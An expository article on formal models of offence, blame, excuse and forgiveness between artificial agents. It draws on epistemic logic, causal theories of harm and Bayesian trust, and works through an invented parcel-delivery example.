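# Offence, Apology, Forgiveness and Reconciliation Between Artificial Agents

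## Agents, preferences and knowledge: what the definitions need

Artificial agents are programs or robots that choose actions based on what they know and prefer. When several of them share an environment, one will sometimes make another worse off, and the two may still have to deal with each other afterwards. Research on offence, apology, forgiveness and reconciliation covers when the harmed agent has grounds for complaint, what the other agent can tell it or give it as compensation, and whether the two go back to cooperating. This research takes its concepts from moral philosophy and most of its formal methods from logic and game theory.

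Much of the difficulty lies in unintended harm. *Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) describes a simulated workshop where agents fetch tools from a shed to build boxes and bird houses. An agent that keeps a hammer for its whole shift, long after it has finished hammering, holds up every other agent that needs one. It does this because its objective has no term for other agents, not because it is hostile. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) makes the same diagnosis in its title, and adds that avoiding such effects among several agents requires knowing how each agent's actions change the others' rewards.

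Suppose the workshop relies only on punishment, and a rule lowers an agent's standing whenever it causes a bad outcome for another. The rule depends only on outcomes, so an agent that keeps the hammer without knowing that others need it gets the same penalty as one that hoards it to slow its rivals, since the outcome is the same. This happens even though a single message ("others need that") would correct the first agent's ignorance without changing the second agent's behaviour. *AI Apology* (2024), a review of research on apologies by AI systems, distinguishes these cases. When a system carries out exactly the action it intended but the action itself was wrong, the error is a mistake if unintentional and a violation if intentional. A machine can make this distinction only if it has some representation of what the agent knew and what the others wanted.

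### Worlds, knowledge and preference

The standard representation of knowledge starts from a list of the ways things might be, which logicians call possible worlds. Jaakko Hintikka's book *Knowledge and Belief* (1962) laid the foundation for this approach, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) explains it with the example of a farmyard that Zoe can hear but cannot see. The yard may or may not contain a hen, which always clucks, and may or may not contain a dog, which never barks, so there are four possible worlds. In the actual world, there is a hen and no dog. Zoe hears clucking, so she can rule out both worlds without a hen, but she cannot tell the world with only a hen from the world with a hen and a dog. She therefore knows that there is a hen, because every world she cannot tell apart from the actual one has a hen, but she does not know whether there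 is a dog.

In symbols, write $w \sim_a w'$ when agent $a$ cannot tell world $w$ from world $w'$, and $K_a\varphi$ for "$a$ knows that $\varphi$". Then

$$w \vDash K_a\varphi \quad\text{if and only if}\quad w' \vDash \varphi \text{ for every } w' \text{ such that } w \sim_a w'.$$

The relation $\sim_a$, which links worlds that agent $a$ cannot tell apart, has to be an equivalence relation. Every world is related to itself, the relation holds in both directions, and if it links $w$ to $v$ and $v$ to $u$, it also links $w$ to $u$. This requirement leads to S5, a fairly demanding logic of knowledge in which whatever an agent knows is true and the agent always knows whether it knows something.

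That last principle matters for excuses. An agent that is ignorant in the S5 sense knows that it doesn't know, and could in principle ask. The model cannot represent an agent to which the question has never occurred, because its stock of statements is fixed in advance. Logics of awareness exist for that case. Real software is often in this second condition, so the standard model somewhat overstates what an ignorant agent could have done.

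Knowledge alone does not make anything good or bad for anyone. Azimipour and Naumov (2021), in *If You're Happy, Then You Know It*, add the missing piece. Their epistemic model with preferences consists of a set of worlds, a record of which statements are true in which worlds, and two relations for each agent: the "cannot tell apart" relation and a preference order over worlds. The order is strict and transitive, but it may leave some pairs of worlds unranked. On this basis they define two attitudes. An agent is sad about a statement when

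- it knows that the statement is true,
- it prefers every world where the statement is false to every world where it is true, and
- the statement is false in at least one world.

Happiness reverses the preference and keeps the rest. Both words are labels for these conditions, and a program can satisfy them without feeling anything.

Their small example has four worlds. In the first, Sanaz sends Pavel no gift. In the second, she sends a gift but the post loses it. In the third, the gift arrives but Pavel's thank-you note is lost. In the fourth, both the gift and the note arrive. Sanaz cannot tell a lost gift from a lost note, since she hears nothing either way. Pavel cannot tell whether a gift was lost or never sent, or whether his note arrived. Both prefer any world where he gets the gift to any world where he does not, and both would rather she sent nothing than have the post lose the gift.

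In the world where the post loses the gift, Pavel is sad that he has received nothing. Sanaz does not know that he is sad because, for all she can tell, he received the gift and his note was lost. Pavel cannot tell whether she was unlucky or neglectful. Each agent lacks the fact that would let it read the other correctly, which under the definitions is whatever would distinguish two worlds that the agent cannot tell apart. Offence needs a different example, because no agent's choice of action causes the harm in this one.

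### A delivery at the wrong hour

In an invented example, agent A delivers a parcel to agent B in the morning or the evening. The morning suits A's route slightly better. B's payoffs depend on which of two types it is.

| | Morning delivery | Evening delivery |
|---|---|---|
| A's payoff | 1 | 0 |
| B's payoff if B is a morning type | 2 | 0 |
| B's payoff if B is an evening type | −4 | 2 |

A assigns probability 0.9 to B's being a morning type. B is in fact an evening type. A third agent, C, knows B's type.

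What A does depends on what it maximises. A selfish A maximises its own payoff and delivers in the morning, whatever B's type. A considerate A maximises the sum of both payoffs, and since it does not know B's type it has to work with the expected sum:

$$\text{morning: } 1 + 0.9 \times 2 + 0.1 \times (-4) = 2.4, \qquad \text{evening: } 0 + 0.9 \times 0 + 0.1 \times 2 = 0.2.$$

So the considerate A also delivers in the morning. B gets −4 when it could have had 2, and the true sum is −3 when it could have been 2. A would have delivered in the evening if it had known B's type, or if it had put the probability that B is a morning type below 5/8. At exactly 5/8, the two options break even.

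This way of being considerate is close to one that Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues built into learning agents. They give the acting agent a reward that sums its own reward and the expected reward of each other agent, with each term multiplied by a "caring coefficient". The expectation is taken over a probability distribution for what the others value. With both coefficients at 1, the formula yields the considerate A, and with B's coefficient at 0, it yields the selfish one. At A's estimate of 0.9, A delivers in the morning if its coefficient for B is zero or higher, because the morning looks better for both parties. If A knew the truth, it would deliver in the evening with any coefficient above 1/6. A single morning delivery by an A that doesn't know the truth is therefore no evidence of how much A cares about B.

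One could object that a really considerate agent would not risk imposing a −4 on another agent. *Be Considerate* also has a variant that replaces the expected value for others with the worst value that has a nonzero probability. Under that rule the morning scores 1 − 4 = −3 and the evening scores 0, so A waits until the evening and does no harm. However, the rule would serve nine morning types badly to protect one evening type. Whether A owes B this caution is a moral question that the payoffs do not settle. In the running example, "considerate" means maximising the expected sum.

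The example also fits the logical model. Azimipour and Naumov give a version in which each agent assigns a numerical utility to each world instead of only ranking the worlds. An agent's degree of sadness about a statement can then be as large as the smallest gap in utility between a world where the statement is true and a world where it is false. Let the four worlds be the combinations of B's type and the delivery hour. After the delivery, B can tell all four apart, while A can see the hour but not the type. By the definition, B is not sad about the morning delivery, because in some worlds B is a morning type and welcomes it. B is sad that an evening type got a morning delivery, and the degree is 4, the gap between −4 and the next worst payoff, 0.

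But B's loss from A's choice was 6, from 2 down to −4. The two figures differ because sadness depends on how the actual world compares with every other world, including worlds where B has different tastes, which A could not have brought about. A complaint against A must be based only on a comparison of the outcomes that were open to A. The logic of happiness and sadness therefore covers knowledge and preferences, but a definition of offence must also include actions.

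### Trust and Bayes' rule

B is uncertain about what sort of agent A is. Economists who study trust in games treat it as voluntary exposure to risk based on beliefs about the other party, and *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games* (2026) applies this idea to people who rely on AI systems. B takes such a risk when it lets A choose the hour of delivery. We can then define B's trust in A as the belief behind that choice, which is the probability B assigns to A being considerate.

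Treating trust as a probability brings some discipline with it. If B gave 0.6 to "A is considerate" and 0.5 to "A is selfish", and there were no other possibility, somebody could sell B a ticket on each at those prices. B would pay 1.1 for a pair of tickets that returns exactly 1. Probability also comes with a rule for learning, Bayes' rule. For an observation $e$,

$$P(\text{considerate} \mid e) = \frac{P(e \mid \text{considerate})\,P(\text{considerate})}{P(e \mid \text{considerate})\,P(\text{considerate}) + P(e \mid \text{selfish})\,P(\text{selfish})}.$$

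Trust changes according to how much more or less likely a considerate agent was than a selfish one to produce the observation. The updated level of trust is then the starting point for the next observation.

Suppose B's trust in A starts at 0.5 and B receives the parcel in the morning. If B knows that A believed B was a morning type, then a considerate A and a selfish A were both certain to come in the morning, so the two likelihoods are equal and trust stays at 0.5. If B instead wrongly assumes that A knew its type, it expects a considerate A to have come in the evening, except for a slip, say, one time in ten. The rule then lowers trust to 0.05/0.55, or about 0.09, and a second morning delivery read the same way lowers it to about 0.01. B applies the rule correctly both times, but its mistake about what A knew leaves it nearly certain of something false, and punishment by outcome builds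 in that mistake permanently.

In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) tested language models on this sort of updating, using games of twenty questions and the classification of fictional proteins from successive experiments. The models generally violated Bayes' rule when they updated their beliefs from the conversation alone, but did much better once they could reason at length and run code. The result shows that capable models can do the calculation. However, neither task required them to infer another agent's motives, so it remains open whether they would use the right likelihoods when judging another agent, which B failed to do.

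Some designs use a simpler score. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026), language-model negotiators keep a private trust score between 0 and 1 for each other party. After every episode the model rates the party's conduct, giving 0.5 if there was no clear evidence, and the new score is a weighted sum of the old score and the rating. If the weights were 0.7 for the old score and 0.3 for the rating, for example, an uninformative episode would lower a score of 0.9 to 0.78, whereas Bayes' rule would leave it at 0.9. A moving average is useful when partners change their behaviour, because old evidence should then count for less. But it doesn't account for what the other agent knew, unless the model happens to consider this when rating the conduct.

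### Origins of the subject

Interest in forgiveness between machines, or between people with the help of machines, goes back to the online reputation systems of the mid-2000s. These systems collected reports of members' past behaviour and left each member to decide whom to deal with. Some researchers objected that people inevitably break norms and sometimes deserve forgiveness, and proposed software agents to help offenders and victims reach it. In the 2010s, evolutionary game theorists treated apology and forgiveness as strategies and studied whether they could spread through simulated populations. Agents built on language models can now apologise and forgive in ordinary words. In *From Apology to Action* (2026), agents can also transfer some of their own points when they apologise. When they could offer only words, some cooperated after apologising and others went on as before.

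## What counts as an offence, and when it is unintentional

The word "offence" can refer to an act against someone or to the feeling of being affronted. A system that settles complaints between agents needs to define offence as an act, because the feeling varies too much. *Subjective Isms?* (2024), a paper on detecting abusive language, treats the degree of offence as something only the offended person can know. It also cites the philosopher Sneddon's view that people give claims of offensiveness more credence than they deserve. Agents that could receive compensation would also have a motive to exaggerate if offence were defined by feeling, because declaring oneself offended would be enough to create a debt.

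There is no standard definition of offence between artificial agents. The definition below combines existing ideas in a new way. It takes preferences and knowledge from the epistemic models already described, and the idea of an available alternative from the logic of blame. The idea of what an agent may expect comes from work on harm and obligations.

### Three conditions for an offence

Let $w$ be the situation just before A acts, including facts A does not know, such as B's type. Let $u_B(a,w)$ be B's payoff if A does $a$ in situation $w$, and suppose that A did $a$.

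An offence requires at least that B is worse off by its own preferences, meaning that $u_B(a,w) < u_B(o)$ for some possible outcome $o$. Being worse off by somebody else's standards is not enough. If A thinks that evening deliveries are bad for everyone, an evening delivery still does not harm an evening type. Other definitions leave open whose standards apply. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, allow any utility function, and note that when a parent refuses a child ice cream, it may be right to use the parent's view of what is good for the child. We use B's own ranking because neither A nor B is the other's guardian.

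That condition alone is very weak, because almost any outcome could have been better. A must also have had an alternative that was better for B, which means an available action $a'$ such that

$$u_B(a,w) < u_B(a',w).$$

This excludes bad weather, lost post and B's wish that it had different tastes. When both conditions hold, A has harmed B. Azimipour and Naumov describe a related definition by Lorini and Schwarzentruber, in which an agent is disappointed about something undesirable only if it knows that others could have prevented it. Harm doesn't require this knowledge, so A has harmed B even if B never finds out that there was an alternative.

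The last condition is that B has standing to complain. Beckers and colleagues discuss a story in which Batman thinks about giving Robin a set of golf clubs and then keeps them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs and Batman could have handed them over, so both conditions above hold, but it sounds odd to say that Robin has a grievance. Let $E_B(a)$ be the set of actions open to A that B was entitled to have A choose instead of $a$. Then A offends B by doing $a$ in $w$ if and only if

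$$\text{there is an } a' \in E_B(a) \text{ such that } u_B(a,w) < u_B(a',w).$$

If $E_B(a)$ is empty, B has no complaint, however much it dislikes what A did.

The contents of $E_B(a)$ must come from something other than the payoffs. Beckers and colleagues use a "default utility", a level that the agent could reasonably expect, and count an outcome as harm only if it leaves the agent below that level. If Robin had been Batman's caddy for years and received new clubs every season, the default would include the clubs. A waiter who gets no tip falls below the default in the United States but not in European countries where nobody expects one. Beckers and colleagues offer no general recipe for choosing the default. They regard this flexibility as an advantage, because people who disagree about harm often disagree about the default.

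Software agents can be more explicit. In *Synchronous Agents, Verification, and Blame*, Kharraz, Azzopardi and colleagues (2023) give two interacting agents a formal contract of obligations, permissions and prohibitions, and assign blame when one of them violates it. Under such a contract, $E_B(a)$ would contain the actions that would have met A's obligations to B. In *Forgiveness and Negative Partiality*, Brandt (2024) holds that only the victim, or someone closely connected to the victim, has the standing to forgive. The same restriction is sensible for complaints, because otherwise any bystander could demand an apology.

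### When an offence is unintentional

An offence is unintentional if A did not know that its action was worse for B than an alternative B was entitled to. In terms of the situations that A cannot tell apart, the condition is that

$$\text{for some } w' \sim_A w, \quad u_B(a,w') \ge u_B(a',w') \text{ for every } a' \in E_B(a).$$

The formula means that, for all A could tell, B had no better option to demand. It assumes that A knows the rules, so $E_B(a)$ is the same in $w$ and $w'$ and A is ignorant only of what B likes. It also assumes that A did what it chose to do, so it doesn't cover slips in carrying out an action.

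Suppose the terms of delivery entitle B to the hour that suits it, so that $E_B(\text{morning})$ contains the evening. B is an evening type, so the morning delivery is an offence and leaves B 6 units worse off. The considerate A chose the morning because its expected sum was 2.4 against 0.2. The offence is unintentional because A could not rule out that B was a morning type, which would do better with the morning.

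The selfish A gets the same verdict if it is equally ignorant, because "unintentional" describes only what A knew.

"Unintentional" is also narrower here than in everyday use. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) proposes that, roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would have acted differently had its action made no difference to that outcome. By this test, the workshop agent that keeps the hammer after hearing that others need it doesn't intend to delay them, because it would keep the hammer even if nobody were waiting. But it knows that it is delaying them, so its offence is not unintentional under the definition above.

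Human conversation sometimes follows a harsher rule. *Towards socially-competent and culturally-adaptive artificial agents* (2023) discusses remarks that damage another speaker's "face", the sociologist Erving Goffman's term for the image a person presents to others. People treat such a remark as intended even if the speaker was only absent-minded, because society regards talking as deliberate. A robot that pleaded absent-mindedness could make matters worse. The definition above is therefore better suited to agents that can examine each other's information than to small talk.

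### Harm that another agent would have done anyway

The definition compares what B got with what it would have got if A had acted differently. Philosophers call this the counterfactual comparative account of harm. It fails when a second cause would have had the same effect anyway. In an example that Beckers and colleagues take from the philosopher Bradley, Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before he is hit by a cannonball that would have killed him. He would have been no better off without the heart attack, so the account implies that the heart attack did not harm him.

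The same thing can happen on a doorstep. Let $R_A = 1$ if A rings B's bell at seven, $R_D = 1$ if a second courier, D, rings a minute later, and $W = 1$ if B wakes. D rings only if A has not, and either ring wakes B:

$$R_D = 1 - R_A, \qquad W = \max(R_A, R_D).$$

A rings, D does not, and B wakes. If A had stayed away, D would have rung and B would still have woken. Nothing else A could have done would have been better for B, so on the simple comparison A has done no harm. D did nothing, so D has done no harm either.

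Beckers and colleagues replace the simple comparison with Halpern's definition of actual causation. When testing what would have happened without A's ring, one may hold other variables at the values they really had. D in fact stayed silent, so hold $R_D$ at 0, set $R_A$ to 0, and B sleeps on. A's ring therefore caused B to wake. On their definition, an action harms an agent if

- the agent's utility from the outcome is below the default, and
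- doing this action rather than some alternative caused this outcome rather than a better one.

They call the harm strict if, in addition, the alternative would not actually have led to something worse. A's ring is a strict harm because the alternative would have led to the same result.

This test is better when there are many agents, because under the other test each of several careless couriers could excuse itself by saying that another was ready to ring. The two tests agree when no other courier is waiting, as in the main delivery example.

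*Counterfactual harm* (2022), by Richens, Beard and Thompson, offers a competing definition that compares what the agent did with a default action instead of a default utility. Beckers and colleagues object that an agent then cannot do harm by performing the default action. Suppose a doctor follows the clinical guidelines and the patient has a rare allergic reaction far worse than the original illness. The doctor surely harmed the patient, though not culpably. Richens and colleagues reply that the definition Beckers and colleagues use is too permissive, since it lets one choose any contingency under which the action counts as harmful. They also say that the two definitions nearly coincide for strict harm.

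For offences, the objection to default actions is the more serious one. If A's usual morning round were the default action, A could never harm an evening type by keeping to it, and the question of what A knew would never arise. Strict harm with a default utility avoids this problem and also answers much of the complaint about permissiveness. A companion paper, *Quantifying Harm* (Beckers et al., 2022), addresses how to measure the size of a harm.

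### Blame and the power to prevent

An agent can do harm without deserving blame. *Blameworthiness in Strategic Games* (Naumov and Tao, 2018) gives a logic for one traditional view of when an agent deserves blame. A group of agents is blameable for a statement if the statement is true and the group had a strategy that would have prevented it from being true. In a real case from 2018 that the paper uses as an example, a four-year-old accidentally shot and killed his cousin with his grandfather's gun. The grandfather did nothing that made the death inevitable, so he is not responsible under logics that tie responsibility to guaranteeing an outcome. But he is blameable under Naumov and Tao's definition, because he could have prevented the death by locking the gun away.

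This works when everyone can see the whole situation. *Knowledge and Blameworthiness* (Naumov and Tao, 2018) extends the logic to agents with incomplete information. In its example, a truck's brakes have failed and a car is approaching the same junction. The car's driver can avoid a collision either by slowing down or by accelerating, depending on the truck's speed, which she doesn't know. She slows down and the vehicles collide. Accelerating would have prevented the collision, but she had no way of knowing that. A self-driving car that received the truck's speed by radio and still slowed down could not use the same defence.

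So the group must have known how to prevent the outcome. Write $\mathrm{Bl}_G\,\varphi$ for "group $G$ is blameable for $\varphi$", and $w \sim_G w'$ when no member of $G$ can tell $w$ from $w'$. After a course of events that began in $w$, $\mathrm{Bl}_G\,\varphi$ holds if and only if

- $\varphi$ is true, and
- there is a joint action $s$ of $G$ such that, from every $w' \sim_G w$, $\varphi$ would be false whenever $G$ does $s$.

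The same action must prevent the outcome in every situation that $G$ considers possible. One consequence is an axiom called Knowledge of Fairness, $\mathrm{Bl}_G\,\varphi \to K_G(\varphi \to \mathrm{Bl}_G\,\varphi)$, which means that if a group is blameable for something, it knew beforehand that it would be blameable if that thing came true. Blame of this kind therefore cannot depend on a fact that the offender learns only afterwards.

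In the delivery example, let $\varphi$ be "B gets the hour it likes less". An evening delivery prevents $\varphi$ if B is an evening type, and a morning delivery prevents it if B is a morning type. No single action works in both situations, so A is not blameable. A and C are blameable as a group, because C knows B's type and the definition pools what the members know. Whether C is to blame for failing to warn A is a question about counsellors.

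Now let $\varphi$ be "B gets −4". An evening delivery gives B either 2 or 0, so it prevents this outcome whatever B's type, and A knows that. By the same definition A *is* blameable, though only the description of what went wrong has changed. Offence is comparative, so "the hour it likes less" is the description that fits, under which A's ignorance excuses it. But "B gets −4" does reflect that A could have been certain of avoiding the worst result and chose not to. The logic cannot express that this result was improbable.

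*Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (2025) shows that an obvious way of extending the know-how condition to decisions with several steps gives the wrong answer. In the paper's example, an agent intuitively knows how to secure an outcome by choosing an action that will leave it unsure of its situation, but the extended definition does not count this as know-how.

### Degrees of blame

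Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner bring in probability. They compare the action $a$ that the agent took with each alternative $a'$, and ask how much more likely $a$ made the bad outcome $\varphi$:

$$\delta = \max\bigl(0,\; P(\varphi \text{ if } a) - P(\varphi \text{ if } a')\bigr).$$

The result then shrinks if the alternative would have cost the agent more. Nobody blames Bob very much for refusing to give up his own life to save Tom, even though his refusal raised the probability of Tom's death from 0 to 1. With $c(a)$ for the expected cost of an action and $N$ for a number larger than any of the costs, the degree of blameworthiness relative to $a'$ is

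$$\delta \times \frac{N - \max\bigl(c(a') - c(a),\, 0\bigr)}{N}.$$

The overall degree is the highest value for any alternative. Choosing $N$ means judging how far cost should reduce blame, and a larger $N$ gives cost less weight. *The Limits of Morality in Strategic Games* (2019) presents a logic of blame that uses the cost of the sacrifice itself as the degree of blameworthiness.

In the delivery example, an evening delivery costs A one unit more than a morning one. With $N = 10$, the cost factor is 0.9, and the morning delivery gets these values:

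| A's probability that B is a morning type | Outcome | Chance if morning | Chance if evening | Degree of blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | B gets the hour it likes less | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 0.9 | B gets −4 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.09 |
| 0 | Either of these | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |

The measure still depends on how one describes the outcome, but much less than before. When A's belief is 0.9, the two descriptions now give 0 and 0.09 instead of "blameless" and "blameable". Once A knows B's type, the two descriptions give the same value.

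An agent can be judged by the probabilities it should have had, rather than those it did have. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a lazy doctor who believes a drug is safe because he has not read its warnings. They would judge him by the probabilities he would have had if he had read the warnings. Similarly, if B's preferred hour were in a file that A never opened, the last row of the table would apply to A, whatever A believed. *Ignorance as an excuse, formally* (2025) likewise grants a full excuse only for certain kinds of ignorance, and so treats culpable ignorance as part of the theory of excuses.

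### Hard cases

Suppose that A can come only at dawn or at noon, and that B would get −4 from either. A causes B's loss but had nothing better to offer, so there is no offence. More often, A could have prevented part of the loss. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner imagine six people in danger and an agent who can pull a lever. If the agent does nothing, all six die. If it pulls the lever, five still die, but the sixth has only a 0.2 probability of dying. An agent that does nothing bears no blame for the five deaths and, if pulling the lever has no downside, a degree of blame of 0.8 for the sixth. A complaint should likewise cover only the part of the loss that A could have prevented.

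Agents may disagree about which options existed. In an example from Beckers and colleagues, a self-driving car finds a stationary car in its path and steers into the safety fence, injuring its driver, Bob. Hitting the stationary car would have injured him more severely. The manufacturer's standard allows a driver ten seconds to react, and the crash was eight seconds away, so the manufacturer had given the car only two options in such cases, to hit the fence or to do nothing. With those options the car harmed Bob but did not strictly harm him. Bob replies that the car had a third option, to alert him, and that he would have steered clear. If he is right that he would have, the harm was strict. Bob and the manufacturer can agree about every preference and payoff and still disagree about whether he has a complaint. To settle such disputes automatically, agents need an agreed list of the actions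 each could have taken.

An agent can also know that it will harm another without knowing how to avoid it. Suppose the example also has an afternoon slot, and A knows that B is either an afternoon type or an evening type, with equal probability. B gets 2 if A comes at the time that suits its type, −12 if A comes at the other of these two times, and −4 if A comes in the morning. Guessing between afternoon and evening has an expected value of −5 for B, so a considerate A comes in the morning, even though it knows that another hour would have been better. If B was entitled to its best hour, this is an offence and it isn't unintentional. Yet A is not blameable for missing the best hour, because it couldn't know which hour that was.

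That result draws the distinction correctly, though it may seem hard on A. A lacked a fact that B could have supplied, and it acted reasonably on the facts it had. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, justified conduct was not wrong, while excused conduct was wrong but not blameworthy. A therefore has an excuse if an act is wrong whenever a better one was available, and a justification if an act is wrong only when the agent's information favoured a different act.

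The definition of unintentional offence handles known risks badly. Knowledge requires certainty, so an A that is 99 per cent sure that B is an evening type still does not *know* it. If a selfish A comes in the morning anyway, its offence counts as unintentional, which is absurd because A is being reckless. *Responsibility in a Multi-Value Strategic Setting* (2024) offers a test that is stricter in one respect. An agent accused of not having chosen another strategy has a weak excuse if its own strategy would have done better against at least one choice by the other agents. The excuse is strong if its own strategy could have done better by at least as wide a margin as the one in the accusation.

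We can treat B's type as the other side's choice and compare the sums of both payoffs. If B had been a morning type, the morning would have beaten the evening by 3 to 0. B is in fact an evening type, so the evening beats the morning by 2 to −3. The margins are 3 and 5, so A has a weak excuse but not a strong one. This comparison separates a small possible gain from a large possible loss, but it ignores how likely each was, and the reckless A gets the same weak excuse as the considerate one. Their degrees of blame for the −4 do differ, at about 0.89 for the reckless A and 0.09 for the considerate A. A workable system would use knowledge to classify the offence and the degree of blame to decide how much the ignorance should count in A's favour.

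The opposite problem is an agent that intends harm but causes none. Suppose a spiteful A maximises its own payoff minus B's. A believes with probability 0.9 that B is a morning type, so the morning is worth $1 - 1.4 = -0.4$ to A and the evening $0 - 0.2 = -0.2$. A comes in the evening to spoil B's day, but B is an evening type and gets 2, its best possible payoff. B is not harmed, so there is no offence. Naumov and Tao's logic gives the same answer, because one of its axioms allows blame only for what is true.

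Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's measure, however, depends on the probabilities before the action. It gives the spiteful A a degree of blameworthiness of 0.8 for bringing about the hour B likes less, although that never happened. They treat causation as a separate ingredient of moral responsibility, so an agent can be highly blameworthy even when no harm has occurred. B has nothing to complain of, but it would be wise to trust A less if it knew A's reasons. It will probably trust A more instead, because the delivery looks considerate.

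The last case concerns preferences about another agent's private affairs. A has an indicator light inside its housing that it can set to red or blue. B, in another building, prefers red. If A sets the light to blue, B is worse off by its own preferences, and A had an alternative that was better for B. If that were enough for an offence, A would have offended B. If a third agent, D, preferred blue, A would offend someone whichever colour it chose, and could avoid this only if the others' preferences changed. Agents could also multiply their grievances by acquiring more preferences about each other. A violated preference is therefore not enough for an offence. Leaving red out of $E_B(\text{blue})$ removes the complaint without treating B as indifferent.

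*Are You the A-hole?* (2026) describes a program for judging everyday moral conflicts that looks for unjustified harm before it considers intent. If the accused acted within their rights, the program finds no such harm and attributes the conflict to unreasonable expectations. The agents in *Empathic Autonomous Agents* (2019) share a value system under which the same action may give two agents different utilities only if its consequences for them can be told apart. The light has the same consequences for B as for a neighbour who never thinks about it, so B's dislike does not count.

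That restriction also rules out some complaints that seem fair. An evening type could object to a morning delivery only if it could show a consequence, such as lost sleep, not just a preference. Appealing to rights avoids this problem, but someone has to decide where those rights end. If B and D share a front door and want their parcels at different hours, both have an interest in what A does, and only a rule about whose preference comes first can keep A from offending one of them. If A's blue light shines through B's bedroom window, B also has an interest in its colour.

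## Excuse and forgiveness: whether an ignorant offender has anything to be forgiven

B gets its parcel at the wrong hour and then learns that A did not know which hour it wanted. It seems natural to say that B should now forgive A. Many philosophers would say that B can't, because of the following argument:

1. B can forgive A for an act only if A is to blame for it.
2. Full ignorance removes blame.
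3. An agent that offends unintentionally acts in full ignorance.
4. So B can excuse an unintentional offence, but it cannot forgive one.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Forgiveness*, most philosophers accept the first premise. They think someone who forgives moves on while still judging that the other party was culpable and had no good excuse. A few, including Neblett and Boleyn-Fitzgerald, disagree. Some psychologists use the word much more broadly, so that a victim forgives simply by getting over the wrong. That usage avoids the puzzle, but it also removes any difference between forgiving an offence and losing the record of it.

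The philosopher Kekes argues that as long as a wrongdoer is blameworthy, the victim has reason to blame and not to forgive. If he were right, and if only blameworthy wrongdoers could be forgiven, nobody could ever be justified in forgiving anyone. The usual reply is that blameworthiness permits blame without requiring it. B may blame A for a deliberate offence, but B makes no mistake if it stops.

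### Ways for B to move on

Suppose B responds to an offence by no longer letting A choose the delivery hour. B might later let A choose again for any of several reasons, but only the last one in this table is forgiveness in the standard sense.

| | What happened | What B then holds |
|---|---|---|
| Justification | A knew B's type but had to spend the evening taking blood to a hospital | A did nothing wrong |
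| Excuse | A did not know B's type and had no way to find out | The act was wrong, but A is not to blame |
| Condonation | A knew B's type and came in the morning to save itself one unit, and B lets it carry on | The act was acceptable, or it was wrong but B will put up with it |
| Forgetting | A did the same, and B's log later overwrites the entry | Nothing |
| Forgiveness | A did the same, and B withdraws the choice of hour and later restores it | The act was wrong and A was to blame |

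Justifications come in two forms. An earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes a stranger who takes a pear from a fruit stand and, when accused of theft, explains that he owns the stand, so he took nothing from anyone. In the current edition, a stranger steps on your foot on purpose to alert you quietly to a pickpocket. Your foot still hurts, but he had a good enough reason. The hospital case is of the second form, since B does lose 6 units, and this is the form that causes trouble for the first premise.

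Philosophers disagree about whether B can forgive and condone the same act. If condoning means believing that the act was not wrong, B can't do both, because forgiving requires the opposite belief. But people also accuse someone of condoning a wrong when he recognises it but doesn't resist it strongly enough. In that sense, B might condone A's offence by forgiving it too readily. Forgiving and condoning would then leave identical entries in B's log, and a program could tell them apart only if it had a standard for how much resistance the offence warranted.

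Forgetting can be hard to recognise in software because an agent's past offences can lose weight without changing its score. *Deliberative Curation* (Johnson, 2026) proposes a protocol for AI agents that jointly maintain a knowledge base. The protocol scores each agent by $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$, where $\alpha$ grows with good outcomes and $\beta$ with bad ones, and both shrink at the same rate while the agent is inactive. An agent with $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 8$ has a score of 0.2, and if both numbers halve, the score is still 0.2. But the next good outcome now raises the score to 0.33, whereas before the decay it would have raised it to only 0.27. The old offences still count against the agent, but it can outweigh them with fewer good outcomes.

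Most philosophers think that a victim forgives for a reason. If you hit your head on a rock and your resentment disappears, they would say you haven't forgiven anyone. Russell disagrees, and sees nothing incoherent in the idea of a forgiveness pill. A penalty that expires on a timer is the software equivalent of that pill, so whether it counts as forgiveness depends on who is right.

### Which kinds of ignorance excuse

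The second premise speaks of full ignorance, and *Ignorance as an excuse, formally* uses a classification by the philosopher Peels to work out what that could be. Let $p$ be a true statement, such as "B is an evening type". An agent can be ignorant of $p$ in four ways:

- In disbelieving ignorance, it believes that $p$ is false.
- In suspending ignorance, it has considered $p$ and suspends belief.
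- In deep ignorance, it neither believes, disbelieves nor suspends belief in $p$. Typically it has never thought about the matter.
- In warrantless ignorance, it believes $p$ but does not know it, as with a lucky guess.

Peels argues that only disbelieving and deep ignorance excuse fully. In his example, a father gives his daughter a piece of chocolate that a maniac has poisoned. The father has no indication that anything is wrong, so he bears no blame. In a second version, he has heard on the news that someone is poisoning chocolate in the neighbourhood, and he notices that the bar is open. He knows that his family often leaves opened bars in the desk, so he gives it to her anyway. This is suspending ignorance, which excuses him only partially, so he is to blame, but less than if he had known about the poison.

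The ignorance must also concern something relevant. Peels lists four possibilities, which also apply to deliveries. A might not know that it owes B a delivery at B's preferred hour. It might not know that it is able to come in the evening, perhaps because it thinks the van is booked. It might not know which hour would satisfy B. Or it might know all that and fail to foresee that coming in the morning would deprive B of sleep.

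*Ignorance as an excuse, formally* turns the two fully excusing kinds into a single logical operator. "The agent is excusably ignorant that $\varphi$", written $I\varphi$, is true at a world $w$ under this condition:

$$w \vDash I\varphi \quad\text{if and only if}\quad w \vDash \varphi \text{ and } w' \nvDash \varphi \text{ for every accessible } w' \neq w.$$

The accessible worlds are the scenarios the agent entertains, so the agent is excusably ignorant of a truth if that truth holds in none of the other scenarios. A statement may be false in a scenario or have no truth value there, and the logic uses the lack of a truth value to represent deep ignorance. Someone who has never heard of the novel *Midnight's Children* may wonder whether Kashmir is in India. She entertains scenarios where it is and scenarios where it isn't, but "Salman Rushdie wrote *Midnight's Children*" has no truth value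 in any of them.

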